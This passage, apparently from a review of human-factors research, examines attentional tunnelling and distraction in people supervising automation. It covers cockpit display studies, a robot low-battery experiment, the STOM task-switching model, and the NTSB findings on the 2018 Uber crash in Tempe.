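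### Three-dimensional guidance displays

The highway-in-the-sky display is the standard example of a compelling display, and the pooled miss rates were highest among its users. Wickens and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Wickens and Alexander as finding that pilots more often failed to detect hazards in their flight path when three-dimensional displays inside the cockpit attracted their attention. Van der Burg and colleagues describe the same paper as showing that pilots missed a significant proportion of outside events, such as an obstacle on the runway, while attending to a head-up display. The display's location matters because a display inside the cockpit takes the pilot's eyes off the runway, so some misses could come from looking down, whereas misses with a head-up display would have to come from attention itself.

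According to *Executive Control*, pilots who flew with conventional instruments had none of these failures. In the pooled data, however, about a third of pilots without the highway display also missed wholly unexpected events outside, so the display seems to make an existing problem worse.

Iani and Wickens tested the concern directly in their experiment with the shifting weather system. The 40 pilots, who averaged 430 hours of experience, each flew three eight-minute approaches by hand. Half followed a tunnel of green boxes drawn over a computer-generated picture of the terrain. The others saw the same terrain but read their headings and altitudes as text. The storm changed direction four minutes into the last approach, and about 45 seconds later the pilots had to choose between a short path to the runway and a detour. For half the pilots the storm was a real threat to the short path, and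 for the rest it was a mild one that would stay clear of it. Half the pilots also heard a controller mention the storm. Five pilots were assigned to each of the eight combinations of display, threat and controller message.

Tunnel users noticed the storm's new direction more often than the others did, at 60% against 20%, whereas they should have noticed it less often if the tunnel had captured their attention. They also flew more accurately, straying 15 metres from the path on average, compared with 203 metres for the others. The tunnel users' flying became less precise in the 10 seconds after the storm threatened the short path, which Iani and Wickens take as a sign that they had readily turned from flying to the weather.

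Iani and Wickens suggest that the tunnel can hold a pilot's attention but also makes flying easier, which leaves more capacity for other things. Their experiment may have favoured the second effect. Watching the weather was part of the pilots' job, so a change in it was not a complete surprise, and the map was in the corner of the same screen as the tunnel. The studies that had found tunnelling used truly surprising events that pilots could see only through the windscreen.

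Better noticing did not clearly lead to better decisions. Among pilots who heard no call from the controller, 70% of those with the tunnel kept to the short path, compared with 80% of those without it. Among those who heard the call, the figures were 40% and 50%. With ten pilots in each group, neither difference means much.

### Fault diagnosis and conflict with automation

Diagnosing a fault can hold attention in every way the definition mentions, because the person watches one indicator, considers one explanation and wants to finish the job. *Executive Control* cites the crew of Flight 401 as an example, though one accident is not enough to separate the effect of diagnosis from that of other factors.

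Conflict with automation has better experimental support. It arises when the system and the operator pursue different goals, often because the operator does not know that the system's goal has changed. Dehais and colleagues created such a conflict with a real robot vehicle. Their 23 participants, all French defence staff, sat in a closed room and could see the robot's surroundings only through its camera. The video filled the upper part of a screen, with a map, status indicators and messages below it.

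The mission lasted about four minutes. The robot drove itself to an area and searched for a metal panel. Once it was close, the participant took over with a joystick to read a short message on each side of the panel, which required bringing the camera within 1.5 metres. While the participant was doing this, an experimenter triggered a low-battery event. The robot then took control and headed back to base by the shortest route. The participant could override it by moving the joystick, but only until they released the stick.

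The battery icon on the screen turned orange and a "Low battery" message appeared beneath it. The mode indicator switched to "Supervised" and flashed twice, and the mission stage label changed to "Back to base". No sound accompanied these changes. Participants should have understood them, because the experimenters had explained the low-battery procedure beforehand, told them to let the robot go home immediately, and made each of them practise the procedure once.

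Eight of the 12 participants in the control group kept trying to identify the target. They said afterwards that the robot's behaviour had surprised them, but that they had not noticed the battery warning or the other changes. The other four quickly noticed the failure and let the robot go.

The remaining 11 participants received what Dehais and colleagues call a cognitive countermeasure. It briefly removed the video they were watching, whereas ordinary alarms add information, which is of little use to somebody who cannot detach from what they are doing. When the battery event began, the video vanished for one second. An explanation of the robot's behaviour replaced it for three seconds, and then the video returned with the explanation superimposed for another three seconds. The robot stood still throughout.

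All 11 participants with the countermeasure noticed the failure and understood what the robot was doing, and 10 let it return to base. The other knowingly carried on for 50 seconds, believing that enough power remained, which is perseveration rather than tunnelling. If the countermeasure had no effect, a split as uneven as eight unaware participants out of 12 without it and none out of 11 with it would occur in only about one in a thousand experiments.

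The other measurements point the same way:

| After the battery event | Control group | Countermeasure group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the video | 91% | 60% |
| Areas looked at, out of nine | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Change in rate of gaze shifts between areas | −32% | +328% |
| Heart rate above resting level (beats per minute) | 11.5 | 1.6 |

The heart rates are the hardest to interpret. People in the control group were struggling with a robot that did not respond to their commands, which could have raised their pulse regardless of where their attention was. The gaze figures also partly reflect the countermeasure itself, because people could not look at the video while it was missing or replaced, although this lasted only four seconds.

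A larger difficulty is that the remedy combined several changes, any one of which might have been enough. It removed the video, explained the situation in plain words where people were looking, and stopped the robot, which suspended the conflict and gave them time to read. An explanation laid over the running video might have worked as well, but no group received one.

In the first second after the picture was removed, before any explanation appeared, 9 of the 11 participants looked away from the blank area. Five looked at the battery gauge, three at the mission stage and one at the map. Removing the picture alone therefore seems able to make people look away, and most of them looked somewhere useful. However, the robot had already stopped and the alerts had just changed, so the removal may not have been the only cause. The result also does not show that the participants would have understood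 the problem without the explanation.

Dehais and colleagues regard information removal as a last resort for dangerous situations in which ordinary alerts have failed, because even briefly losing information could be hazardous. They think it might suit head-up displays particularly well, since pilots can find the same information elsewhere in the cockpit.

### Circularity and hindsight

Researchers cannot explain why people stay on a task by calling it compelling if their only evidence that it is compelling is that people stay on it. Iani and Wickens raise this problem and reply that researchers can at least partly avoid it by naming the compelling features in advance, such as a realistic three-dimensional view. In their experiment, the tunnel display had the features that were supposed to capture attention but did not capture it. This failed prediction supports their reply, because a purely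 circular theory makes no predictions that can fail.

Researchers can also establish independently whether a task is interesting. *Executive Control* cites a meta-analysis of phone use while driving, which found that real conversations tended to disrupt driving more than artificial tasks meant to impose similar mental demands. Researchers still have no scale of compellingness, however. They can say that one display is more realistic than another, but not how much longer a pilot will attend to it as a result.

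Judging that a crew attended to something for "longer than optimal" is also prone to hindsight bias. After an accident, any time spent on something else looks excessive, because everyone now knows what the crew should have been watching. The best safeguard is to set the standard before the event, based on the likely consequences. This is sometimes easy. An aircraft at 2,000 feet that descends at 3,000 feet per minute reaches the ground in 40 seconds, so four minutes was too long for the crew of Flight 401 to leave the altitude unmonitored, regardless of how the flight ended. In the robot experiment, the standard was the instruction to let the robot go home immediately.

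Many experiments on tunnelling have no such standard. Begault and colleagues wanted a method of inducing tunnelling repeatedly, without relying on surprise. Their participants memorised sequences of numbers or colours on a touchpad while listening for their own aircraft's call sign in a stream of spoken numbers. The touchpad gave scores and approving sounds for the memory task only, to bias participants towards it. They defined tunnelling as a significant drop in the number of call signs detected. But if only one task is rewarded, neglecting the other may be the right policy. A drop in performance on a second task shows that the first task took attention away from it, but cannot show that it took too much without some account of what each task is worth.

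### Detecting tunnelling as it happens

The countermeasure in the robot experiment started automatically with the battery failure, whether or not the participant was tunnelling. Four people in the control group noticed the failure without help, so some of those who received the countermeasure probably did not need it. A practical system would have to detect tunnelling before intervening.

Dehais and colleagues consider heart rate poorly suited to detecting attentional tunnelling. It varies widely between people, both emotion and effort affect it, and changes are hard to detect over short periods. They found gaze more informative because it shows when attention is stuck and where on the screen. Researchers have also proposed measures based on the brain's electrical activity, but Grivel, Berthelot and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benefits of Zero-Phase or Linear Phase Filters to Design Multiscale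 Entropy* that pilots are more likely to accept a camera than electrodes.

Grivel and colleagues tried to detect tunnelling from how unpredictable a person's gaze was. They measured this with sample entropy. A computer finds pairs of short stretches of a recording that nearly match, then calculates what fraction still match when each stretch is one sample longer. The entropy is the negative natural logarithm of that fraction, so it is 0.22 if 80% of the pairs still match and 0.92 if 40% do. The computer repeats this on smoothed and thinned-out versions of the recording and adds up the results, to capture slow patterns as well as fast ones. Thinning can create spurious slow patterns from fast movements, so Grivel and colleagues developed a better filter to prevent this.

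They tested the method on volunteers using MATB-II, NASA software that combines several simple cockpit-like tasks. To encourage tunnelling, they added a game to one of the tasks, in which the player had to reach a target score with a joystick every 15 seconds. They counted an episode of tunnelling when the player missed an alarm and did not touch any of the secondary tasks for more than 20 seconds. They excluded five of the 20 volunteers because of technical problems and had 15 episodes to study. The entropy of horizontal gaze was higher during tunnelling than in normal periods in most cases, but it was lower in two to four cases, depending on the filter. The new filters separated the two states more clearly than the older method.

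This difference between averages is not enough to show that the measure can detect tunnelling in an individual. Grivel and colleagues do not report how often it would catch tunnelling in a new person, or how often it would raise a false alarm. The problem of the missing standard also applies to their criterion, because a player who ignores the other tasks for 20 seconds to win points may have judged the points worth it.

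False alarms matter a great deal when the remedy blanks part of a display. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a supervisor tunnels in one minute out of 200, and that a detector catches 90% of those minutes but also reacts to 5% of normal ones. Only about one in 12 of its interventions would be justified. A safer design might wait until a critical alert had gone unanswered, which a computer can detect without having to infer the supervisor's state of mind. It would use gaze only to decide where on the screen to put the message.

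## Why overloaded people stay on a task or switch

A detector can intervene only after a supervisor has started tunnelling. To prevent tunnelling, a designer needs to know why people stay on some tasks and readily leave others. Strategic Task Overload Management (STOM) models that choice. Wickens and his colleagues developed it with NASA funding, for astronauts who must cope when life-critical automation fails unexpectedly. *Discrete task switching in overload* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015) sets out the model and the evidence for its numbers.

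### The STOM model

STOM applies when people have so much to do that they must take tasks in turn. A person works on one task (the ongoing task) while the others wait. In the model, the person repeatedly decides, perhaps without noticing, whether to continue the ongoing task or switch and, if they switch, which waiting task to take up.

Four attributes influence the choice. Priority is how much a task matters to the mission, according to instructions or the demands of the job. Interest is how engaging it is. Salience is how strongly it calls attention to itself. A ringing phone is more salient than a message on a screen, and both are more salient than something the person simply has to remember, such as lowering the landing gear. The fourth attribute is difficulty. The original version of the model gave all four equal weight:

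attractiveness = priority + interest + salience − difficulty

An ongoing task is also harder to leave if it is high-priority or interesting. Its salience doesn't make it harder to leave, because people don't need to be alerted to a task they are already doing.

STOM's formula resembles SEEV, the model of where people look, but it scores tasks instead of places. It also splits SEEV's "value" into priority and interest, so it can describe someone who knows which task matters most but does another. On Flight 401, for example, watching the altitude had the highest priority, but it was dull and the only reminder was a half-second chime. STOM has no counterpart to SEEV's "expectancy", which is a drawback in a model of supervision.

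### The meta-analysis behind the numbers

Wickens and colleagues used 31 experiments to estimate how strongly these factors affect people's choices. The firmest result is that people are generally reluctant to switch. Across 25 estimates, people stayed with the ongoing task about 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 58% to 62%). The estimated chance of switching ranged from 28% to 48%, so staying was more common in every estimate.

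Most of these estimates come from laboratory experiments in which people were asked to do two simple tasks equally often and switch between them at random. Anyone who followed the instructions perfectly would have switched half the time, so the 60% measures how much people favour staying despite those instructions. The narrow interval means this laboratory figure is precise, but it may not apply to a pilot with a warning light on and a radio call to answer.

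According to Wickens and colleagues, people are reluctant to switch tasks because switching takes mental effort. This explanation fits one of the studies they include, in which fluent bilinguals switched languages 35% of the time, compared with 24% for people whose English was much stronger than their Spanish. They suggest that under heavy load, people may sometimes switch less and less until they are tunnelling. Their example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators became so engaged in diagnosing a fault that they missed a critical indicator.

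People also prefer easier tasks. In 11 experiments that offered a choice, they took the easier option 63% of the time (±5 percentage points), although in one they slightly favoured the harder option. Wickens and colleagues could not determine whether difficult tasks are harder to leave, because too few studies had examined this.

For the other attributes, the evidence was enough to establish only the direction of the effect. The evidence on interest came mainly from a single study of people searching for information online. The evidence on salience came from research on interruptions and reminders, including a study in intensive care in which tasks with a visual reminder had a 28% advantage over tasks without one.

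Only three studies addressed priority. In one, people asked to prioritise driving over dialling a phone chose steering about two-thirds of the time. In a flight-simulator study, priority affected how long pilots stayed on a task but not necessarily how likely they were to switch to it. This difference matters in supervision because a pilot who returns to the altimeter too late isn't helped by looking at it for longer. The third study found that priority had only a small influence.

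### How reluctance to switch becomes tunnelling

If a person stays with probability s at each decision, the chance that they are still on the same task after n decisions is sⁿ. After five decisions, 8% of people are still on the task if s is 0.60, and 59% if s is 0.90. The average number of decisions up to and including the switch is 1/(1 − s).

| Chance of staying at each decision | Average number of decisions | Still on the task after 5 | Still on the task after 20 |
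|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 90% | 67% |

A small increase in the chance of staying has a much larger effect on people already reluctant to switch. Raising the chance from 0.60 to 0.65 adds less than half a decision to the average stay, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds ten. A slightly more interesting fault, or a slightly quieter alert, could therefore turn a long stay into a very long one. On this account, tunnelling is an extreme case of the ordinary reluctance to switch and needs no special mechanism. Whether a stay counts as tunnelling still depends on the expected harm from neglecting the other tasks.

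How long people stay on a task depends on the length of each decision step as well as on these probabilities. Wickens and colleagues suggest a step of 0.7 seconds, the shortest time that pilots in the flight-simulator study spent on any of six tasks. A 0.60 chance of staying at each step gives an average stay of less than two seconds if steps last 0.7 seconds, but 25 seconds if they last ten seconds.

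For the model to give a person an even chance of staying on one task for four minutes, about as long as the crew of Flight 401 failed to monitor their altitude, the chance of staying at each decision would have to be 0.998 if decisions were 0.7 seconds apart, 0.97 if they were ten seconds apart, or 0.84 if they were a minute apart. Nobody knows which interval is right. Gutzwiller, who tested and revised the model in the dissertation *Switch choice in applied multi-task management*, concludes that defining the relevant period of time is the next major step in understanding these choices.

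The calculation also unrealistically assumes that the chance of staying never changes. In one of Gutzwiller's experiments, people became more likely to leave a task as the returns from continuing it diminished. Tasks also have natural breakpoints. Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg, in *The Role of Individual Differences in Executive Attentional Networks and Switching Choices*, studied switches away from a tracking task, in which people use a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred. They defined a good moment to leave as one when the error was small and not growing. Participants who were better at ignoring distracting arrows in a separate test switched more often at good moments, but did not clearly switch more often overall. The result comes from 27 people and is only just statistically significant, but it suggests that the number of switches is a poor measure of how well somebody manages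 several tasks.

### Sharing a robotic arm with a life-support system

The most realistic test of the model, according to its authors, used two tasks that an astronaut might have to do at the same time. In *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*, Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues trained 54 engineering and psychology students on both tasks for about two hours. One task was to move a simulated robotic arm, with an imaginary astronaut attached to its end, up, across and down along a set path, then back again. Participants steered the arm manually in half of the conditions. In the other half an autopilot steered, but participants still had to slow the arm before corners, watch for hazards and choose camera views.

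The other task was to supervise a life-support system that regulated oxygen, nitrogen and other variables. Each trial included one failure, such as a stuck valve, which the participant had to diagnose and repair. For six trials a decision aid diagnosed the failure and gave advice. On the seventh it showed only that something had failed, and nobody had told the participants that this could happen.

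Participants had to stop the arm whenever life support needed more than a glance, so they could not properly do both tasks at once. The displays were far enough apart for a head tracker to show which task a participant was attending to. As expected, participants attended more to life support when it had failed and when the arm was on autopilot. During the repair, the autopilot group gave life support 73% of their attention on the sixth trial, when they had the aid, and 83% on the seventh, when they did not.

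The researchers then used participants' own ratings of the two tasks to predict how they divided their attention. The eight conditions combined manual or automatic arm, sixth or seventh trial, and before or during the repair. Predicted and observed attention correlated at 0.979, so the model accounted for 96% of the variance.

This evidence is much weaker than it sounds. There were only eight data points, and the model made only six different predictions because it used the same ratings for the sixth and seventh trials before the failure occurred. Also, only 11 participants rated interest and salience separately for the periods before and during a repair. Participants rated difficulty only once for the last trials, so the researchers used a separate analysis of workload to infer how much harder the repair was without the aid.

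More importantly, the researchers changed the formula after seeing the results. They dropped priority, which contributed little and made some versions fit worse. They also reversed the sign for difficulty, because people had consistently spent longer on the harder task:

attractiveness = interest + salience + difficulty

Reversing the sign mattered because, with the original minus sign, the same ratings wrongly predict that people would have attended less to life support both when the aid vanished and when the arm was on autopilot. Fitting a formula to the data can suggest a better model, but that model still has to be tested on new data.

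Wickens and colleagues give a reasonable argument for the change. With only two tasks, participants never had to choose between waiting tasks, so a preference for easier ones could not appear. They propose that people choose easy tasks when several are waiting but stay longer on difficult ones once they have started, perhaps because leaving would mean losing information held in memory. They say their earlier meta-analysis found this tendency, although it had reported too few studies to estimate it. Wickens, Gutzwiller and colleagues (2016), in a later journal article, *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control*, include this tendency among the model's predictions.

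The rise from 73% to 83% could also have a simpler explanation. Repairing life support without the aid takes more work, so a sensible person would spend more time on it even with no special tendency to get stuck. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to measure when people leave a task and what they neglect as a result, as well as how they divide their time.

The experiment provides even less evidence about priority, because the instructions stated clearly that both tasks were equally important.

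### Tests with four competing tasks

Other tests of STOM used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB-II), the NASA software that Grivel and colleagues used when they tried to detect tunnelling from gaze. In the usual version, participants track a moving circle with a joystick, watch lights and gauges, keep two fuel tanks filled, and change radio settings when they hear their call sign. In several of the STOM tests, participants could use only one hand, so they had to choose between tasks.

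The first of these tests gave the model some support. In Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg (2014), *Workload overload modeling*, greater difficulty reduced switching, and priority determined whether greater difficulty made people spend longer on a task. In a later experiment, Gutzwiller and Danielle Sitzman kept difficulty constant and told participants to favour one task or to treat all four equally. The instruction affected neither how often people switched nor how long they spent on a task. Researchers call this apparent disregard for importance "priority neglect".

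Those tests inferred attention from people's manual actions, so they could not detect when someone looked at a gauge without touching anything. Zabala (2020), in *Validating the STOM Model Using MATB II and Eye-tracking*, added an eye tracker. He asked one group to prioritise the tracking task and the other to treat all the tasks equally. Everyone did one ten-minute trial with easy tracking and one with difficult tracking.

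The first group understood the instruction and rated tracking as more important than the other group did, but they did not switch to it significantly more often or leave it significantly less often. They looked at it for about 34 seconds longer per trial on average, but this difference was not significant and, with so few participants, could easily be chance. Zabala had planned to test 80 people but tested only 27 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. His results are therefore stronger evidence against a very large effect of priority than against a modest one.

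According to the STOM model, people should be reluctant to switch to a difficult task but tend to stay on it once they have started. People looked at the tracking task for longer when it was difficult (263 seconds, against 217 when it was easy), which fits the idea that difficult tasks hold attention. However, they also switched to it more often (24 times against 20) and left it more often (25 against 20), which contradicts the model.

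The way Zabala made tracking difficult may explain this. The circle moved more and the joystick responded more slowly, so the circle drifted off sooner and people had to return to it sooner. Zabala mentions a similar theory by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, in which disturbances prompt people to switch. In SEEV's terms, the harder task had a higher bandwidth and people expected it to need attention more often. The experiment therefore varied expectancy, which STOM leaves out, along with difficulty.

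People who switched between tasks still missed events. Participants failed to notice 176 of the 1,122 events for which Zabala analysed how quickly people looked, and 152 of those missed were in the monitoring task, the one most like supervising automation.

### Do people put the most important task first?

Wickens and colleagues were puzzled that priority had only a weak effect in the robotic-arm experiment. They suggest that people experience a task's interest, difficulty and salience throughout the task, whereas they learn its priority from instructions beforehand and are not reminded of it. If so, telling supervisors that monitoring comes first will not achieve much when they are overloaded. Monitoring automation that is working normally is dull and undemanding, so almost any other task will be more attractive. It would be better to make the critical information conspicuous and quick to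 check, or to have one person do nothing but monitor.

Other experiments show that people can follow priorities, even in the same task battery. Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, gave each participant a target for tracking error. The target was one standard deviation better than the participant's average in practice for one group, and one standard deviation worse for the other. Among the 34 people analysed, those with the harder target spent 51% of their time looking at the tracking task, compared with 27% for the others.

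Sato and colleagues think that earlier experiments found little effect because they gave only vague spoken instructions, so participants could not tell whether they were giving a task enough attention. Their results fit this explanation better than the idea that people need constant reminders, since their participants received no continuous feedback on their tracking. But the comparison was also more extreme than in the earlier studies, because they had in effect asked the second group, which they call "equal priority", to let tracking slip. Some of the difference probably came from that group neglecting tracking.

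Following the priority made participants worse at monitoring engine gauges, a task they did with the help of an alerting system that gave false alarms 30% of the time. When a fault was real, those with the demanding tracking target took 3.75 seconds to respond and made errors 11% of the time, compared with 2.42 seconds and 3% for the others. A supervisor's monitoring can therefore get worse because she follows instructions that emphasise another task.

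People can also work out priorities for themselves. In *Attention control in a demanding dynamic time-sharing environment* (Kulomäki, Oksama and colleagues, 2021), 19 students watched four moving pointers and reset each one as it reached a mark. They earned 10 points for an accurate reset and lost points for an early or late one. The busiest pointer needed a reset about every three seconds and the slowest about every 12. Nobody told the students which pointers mattered most, but almost from the start they looked more at the busier ones. In a second experiment, 18 other students adapted nearly as fast even though the arrangement changed every minute.

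Their adaptation was incomplete. By Senders's standard of two looks per event, the students in the first experiment looked too rarely at the busiest pointer and too often at the two slowest. Every accurate reset in this experiment earned the same reward, so a pointer was important only because its events were frequent. For a supervisor, the most important event may often be one that almost never happens. The students' behaviour shows that people quickly learn where events and rewards come from, which is closer to expectancy in SEEV than to priority in STOM.

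These experiments suggest that overloaded people respond to a task's importance when it comes with a definite target or shows up in frequent rewards, and respond much less when it is only stated in a briefing. They do not support the claim that overloaded people ignore importance. Experience may also help. Most of the participants were students, and Wickens and colleagues cite evidence that experts scan more optimally than less skilled people. But the same paper cites several aviation cases in which trained crews neglected their most important task.

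In practice, instructions to supervisors could replace "monitoring comes first" with a specific requirement, such as checking the altitude every ten seconds. However, Sato and colleagues set their target for tracking, a task that constantly demands action, so their experiment does not show whether a similar target would keep people checking a display where nothing usually happens.

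## Distraction by other tasks and by unrelated thoughts

STOM describes people who have too much to do, but a supervisor often has little to do when her automation is working well. A message, a billboard or a thought about dinner can then distract her, even though she has no other duty to attend to.

### Eyes, hands and mind

Distraction can occupy a driver's eyes, hands or mind, and each interferes with a different stage of responding to a hazard. A driver reading a phone cannot see a hazard, except perhaps at the edge of her vision. If she is unwrapping a sandwich, she may see the hazard in good time but respond late because her hands are busy. If she is rehearsing an argument, she may look straight at the hazard and not take it in. Typing a message occupies her eyes, hands and mind at once.

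Experiments with billboards can distinguish where drivers look from what they take in. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, describe one by Strayer and colleagues. Participants drove a simulator with or without a phone conversation, then took a surprise test on the billboards they had passed. Those on the phone were as likely to look at the billboards but recognised fewer of them, so the conversation must have interfered with what they took in.

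It also matters whether the person was interrupted or chose to do something else. A call from air traffic control interrupts a crew, as one did before the Detroit crash. A driver who starts a film on her phone has chosen the distraction, often because the car seems to be driving well without her. Silencing notifications would reduce interruptions but would not stop people from choosing to do something else.

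If a phone buzzes while a car is steering itself, and the driver glances down, reads the sender's name and looks up again, she is only distracted. If the conversation engrosses her and she reads it for 20 seconds, she is also tunnelling, because she has looked away for longer than the risk of neglecting the road can justify. A single episode can therefore begin as distraction and continue as tunnelling. One sign of the difference is how easily she returns to the road. A driver who reads on through a chime has tunnelled in a way that one who looks up every second or two, or at the first chime, has not. Investigators can seldom check this after a crash, but in one case they had video of the driver's face.

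### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat alone in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the system, with her hands hovering over the wheel, and to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

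| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; system classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to "bicycle" | |
| 1.5 | Classification changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer round it | |
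| 1.2 | Classification changes back to "bicycle"; system predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds; system plans to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system detected the pedestrian early but could not predict where she was going. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement and treated her as a new object. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. By the time the system predicted a collision, it could have prevented one only by braking harder than its set limit. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such cases because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could still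 prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently. The design therefore relied on the operator in emergencies that the system could not handle, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began.

Video of the operator's face showed that she spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9. Her longest glance of the trip, 26.5 seconds, came on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash. A car at the 45 mph speed limit travels a third of a mile in that time. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no interaction. The streaming service's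 records showed that a television programme had been playing on her account throughout the trip.

Most of this behaviour looks more like distraction than tunnelling. The operator kept returning her eyes to the road, and she last looked up before the final alert sounded. About 19 minutes before the crash, while the programme was streaming, an earlier alert warned her that the system was disengaging. She took manual control three seconds later, so a clear signal could evidently regain her attention. The 26.5-second glance, however, is harder to describe as anything but tunnelling.

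The operator also chose to be distracted. The NTSB calls her longest glance "deliberate engagement in visual distraction", and the timing supports this, because the streaming began about three minutes before the car reached public roads. She had therefore decided to have the programme on before this drive could bore or reassure her, although she may already have been reassured by completing the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Investigators concluded that her distraction was a typical effect of complacency. That is plausible, but recordings of where she looked cannot establish what she believed about the car.

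According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Four days after the crash, under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but he knew that somebody would be there. Pilots in the pooled simulator studies missed half of the wholly unexpected events outside the cockpit. The comparison with pilots is imperfect, since Uber's operators often met people crossing away from crosswalks and had trained for it, but it is a reason to think that even an attentive operator might not have noticed the pedestrian in time.

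### What the investigators blamed besides the operator

The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the system. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively and doing too little about their complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture.

Until about five months before the crash, each car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the operator behind the wheel, with a tablet to make recording easier. This let the company run more cars, but it removed a second person who might have seen the pedestrian and whose presence might have kept the operator from watching television. Uber already recorded its operators on video, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no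 evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's before the crash. From April 2017 to February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. The true number of violators was probably higher, because Uber generally checked recordings only after somebody reported a possible violation.

Volvo had built the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, safeguards that did not depend on anyone's attention. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, and its braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so real braking might have done somewhat worse.

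Factors outside the company also contributed. The pedestrian, who had methamphetamine in her blood, crossed where there was no crosswalk, and Arizona's transport department had not adequately overseen the testing of automated vehicles. The operator did not see the pedestrian in time because of the phone, but that does not explain why one person looking at a phone was enough to defeat every safeguard.

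### Drivers using partial automation

Partial automation, now common in ordinary cars, steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. Jalal Eddine and colleagues summarise three studies of where drivers look when using it. Noble and colleagues found that drivers glanced away from the road more often with the automation on and spent more time looking elsewhere. Gaspar and Carney also found that drivers spent more time looking away. Morando and colleagues found that drivers looked at the road 76% of the time when driving manually and 64% with automation, so the time spent looking elsewhere rose by half.

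How dangerous the glances were depends heavily on how long each one lasted, which these percentages do not show. A driver who looks away 36% of the time might face a hazard that she must see within three seconds to avoid. If she never looks away for more than two seconds, she will always have some chance to see it. If she looks away for six seconds at a time, with about 11 seconds on the road in between, she will be looking away for the whole three seconds in 18% of cases. The Tempe operator's share of time spent looking down was close to the share that Morando's drivers spent looking away from the road, but her glances were so dangerous because they were long.

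Jalal Eddine and colleagues tested whether drivers who look around more take in what they see or just let their eyes drift. Their 27 participants drove a simulator for ten minutes manually and ten minutes with partial automation, along a straight highway with no car ahead. Each drive passed ten billboards showing well-known brands. Participants were not told that a memory test would follow. With the automation on, they were more likely to look at the billboards and more likely to recognise them afterwards. Towards the end of the automated drive, they looked at the billboards less but recognised them just as well.

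Automation left drivers with more attention for the billboards, whereas phone conversations left them with less. The team suggests that an easier driving task makes people more likely to attend to irrelevant things at the roadside, and that this harms supervision. The results fit the first claim well, but the second remains a hypothesis because the experiment did not measure how well drivers noticed hazards or took over. Drivers with attention to spare for a billboard might also have some to spare for a pedestrian. Simulator experiments in which automation fails silently while people do other tasks test the effect on supervision more directly.

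### Cameras, reminders and better information

One remedy is to monitor the supervisor's attention. After a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, involving a partially automated car, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged and alerting those who were not, and most replied with plans. The agency later cited inattention and overreliance on automation in a 2018 crash in Culver City, California, as it had in Williston.

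When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that monitored attention in real time. If the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, the system alerted them and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB said these measures began to address the problem, but it had no comparison of operators with and without the cameras. Uber also retrained its operators, limited them to four hours per shift in the driver's seat and cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, so even a good safety record afterwards could not show how much the cameras had helped.

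Set to sound an alert after three seconds of looking away, such a camera would have done so during seven of the operator's last 23 glances in the Tempe recordings. The final alert would have come about three seconds before impact. The agency estimated that hard braking had to begin about two seconds before impact for the car to stop in time, so she would have had only about one second to look up, understand what she saw and brake. The earlier alerts might have helped more, especially the one during the 26.5-second glance, because a supervisor could have learned about the phone more than 20 minutes before the crash. This suggests that alerts are better at correcting a habit of looking away than at preventing a crash seconds before impact, though the operator might also have learned to look up just before the three seconds ran out.

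Another approach is to tell drivers more about the automation. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, compared a basic visual display with one that used sounds, feedback through the steering wheel and an indicator of how close the automation was to its limits. Forty people aged 39 to 65 used one display or the other over three weeks in a simulator. The automation handed back control in situations such as sharp bends, fog and worn-away lane markings. The richer display improved drivers' attention and their awareness of what the automation was doing, but only in some of these situations. Its users also learned more about the automation's limits, but this did not necessarily make them drive better when they had to take over. Because the study took place in a simulator, it is weak evidence of how people behave after weeks of uneventful driving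 on real roads.

Neither approach deals fully with a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. A camera that measures gaze would record her as attentive.

### Mind wandering during monitoring

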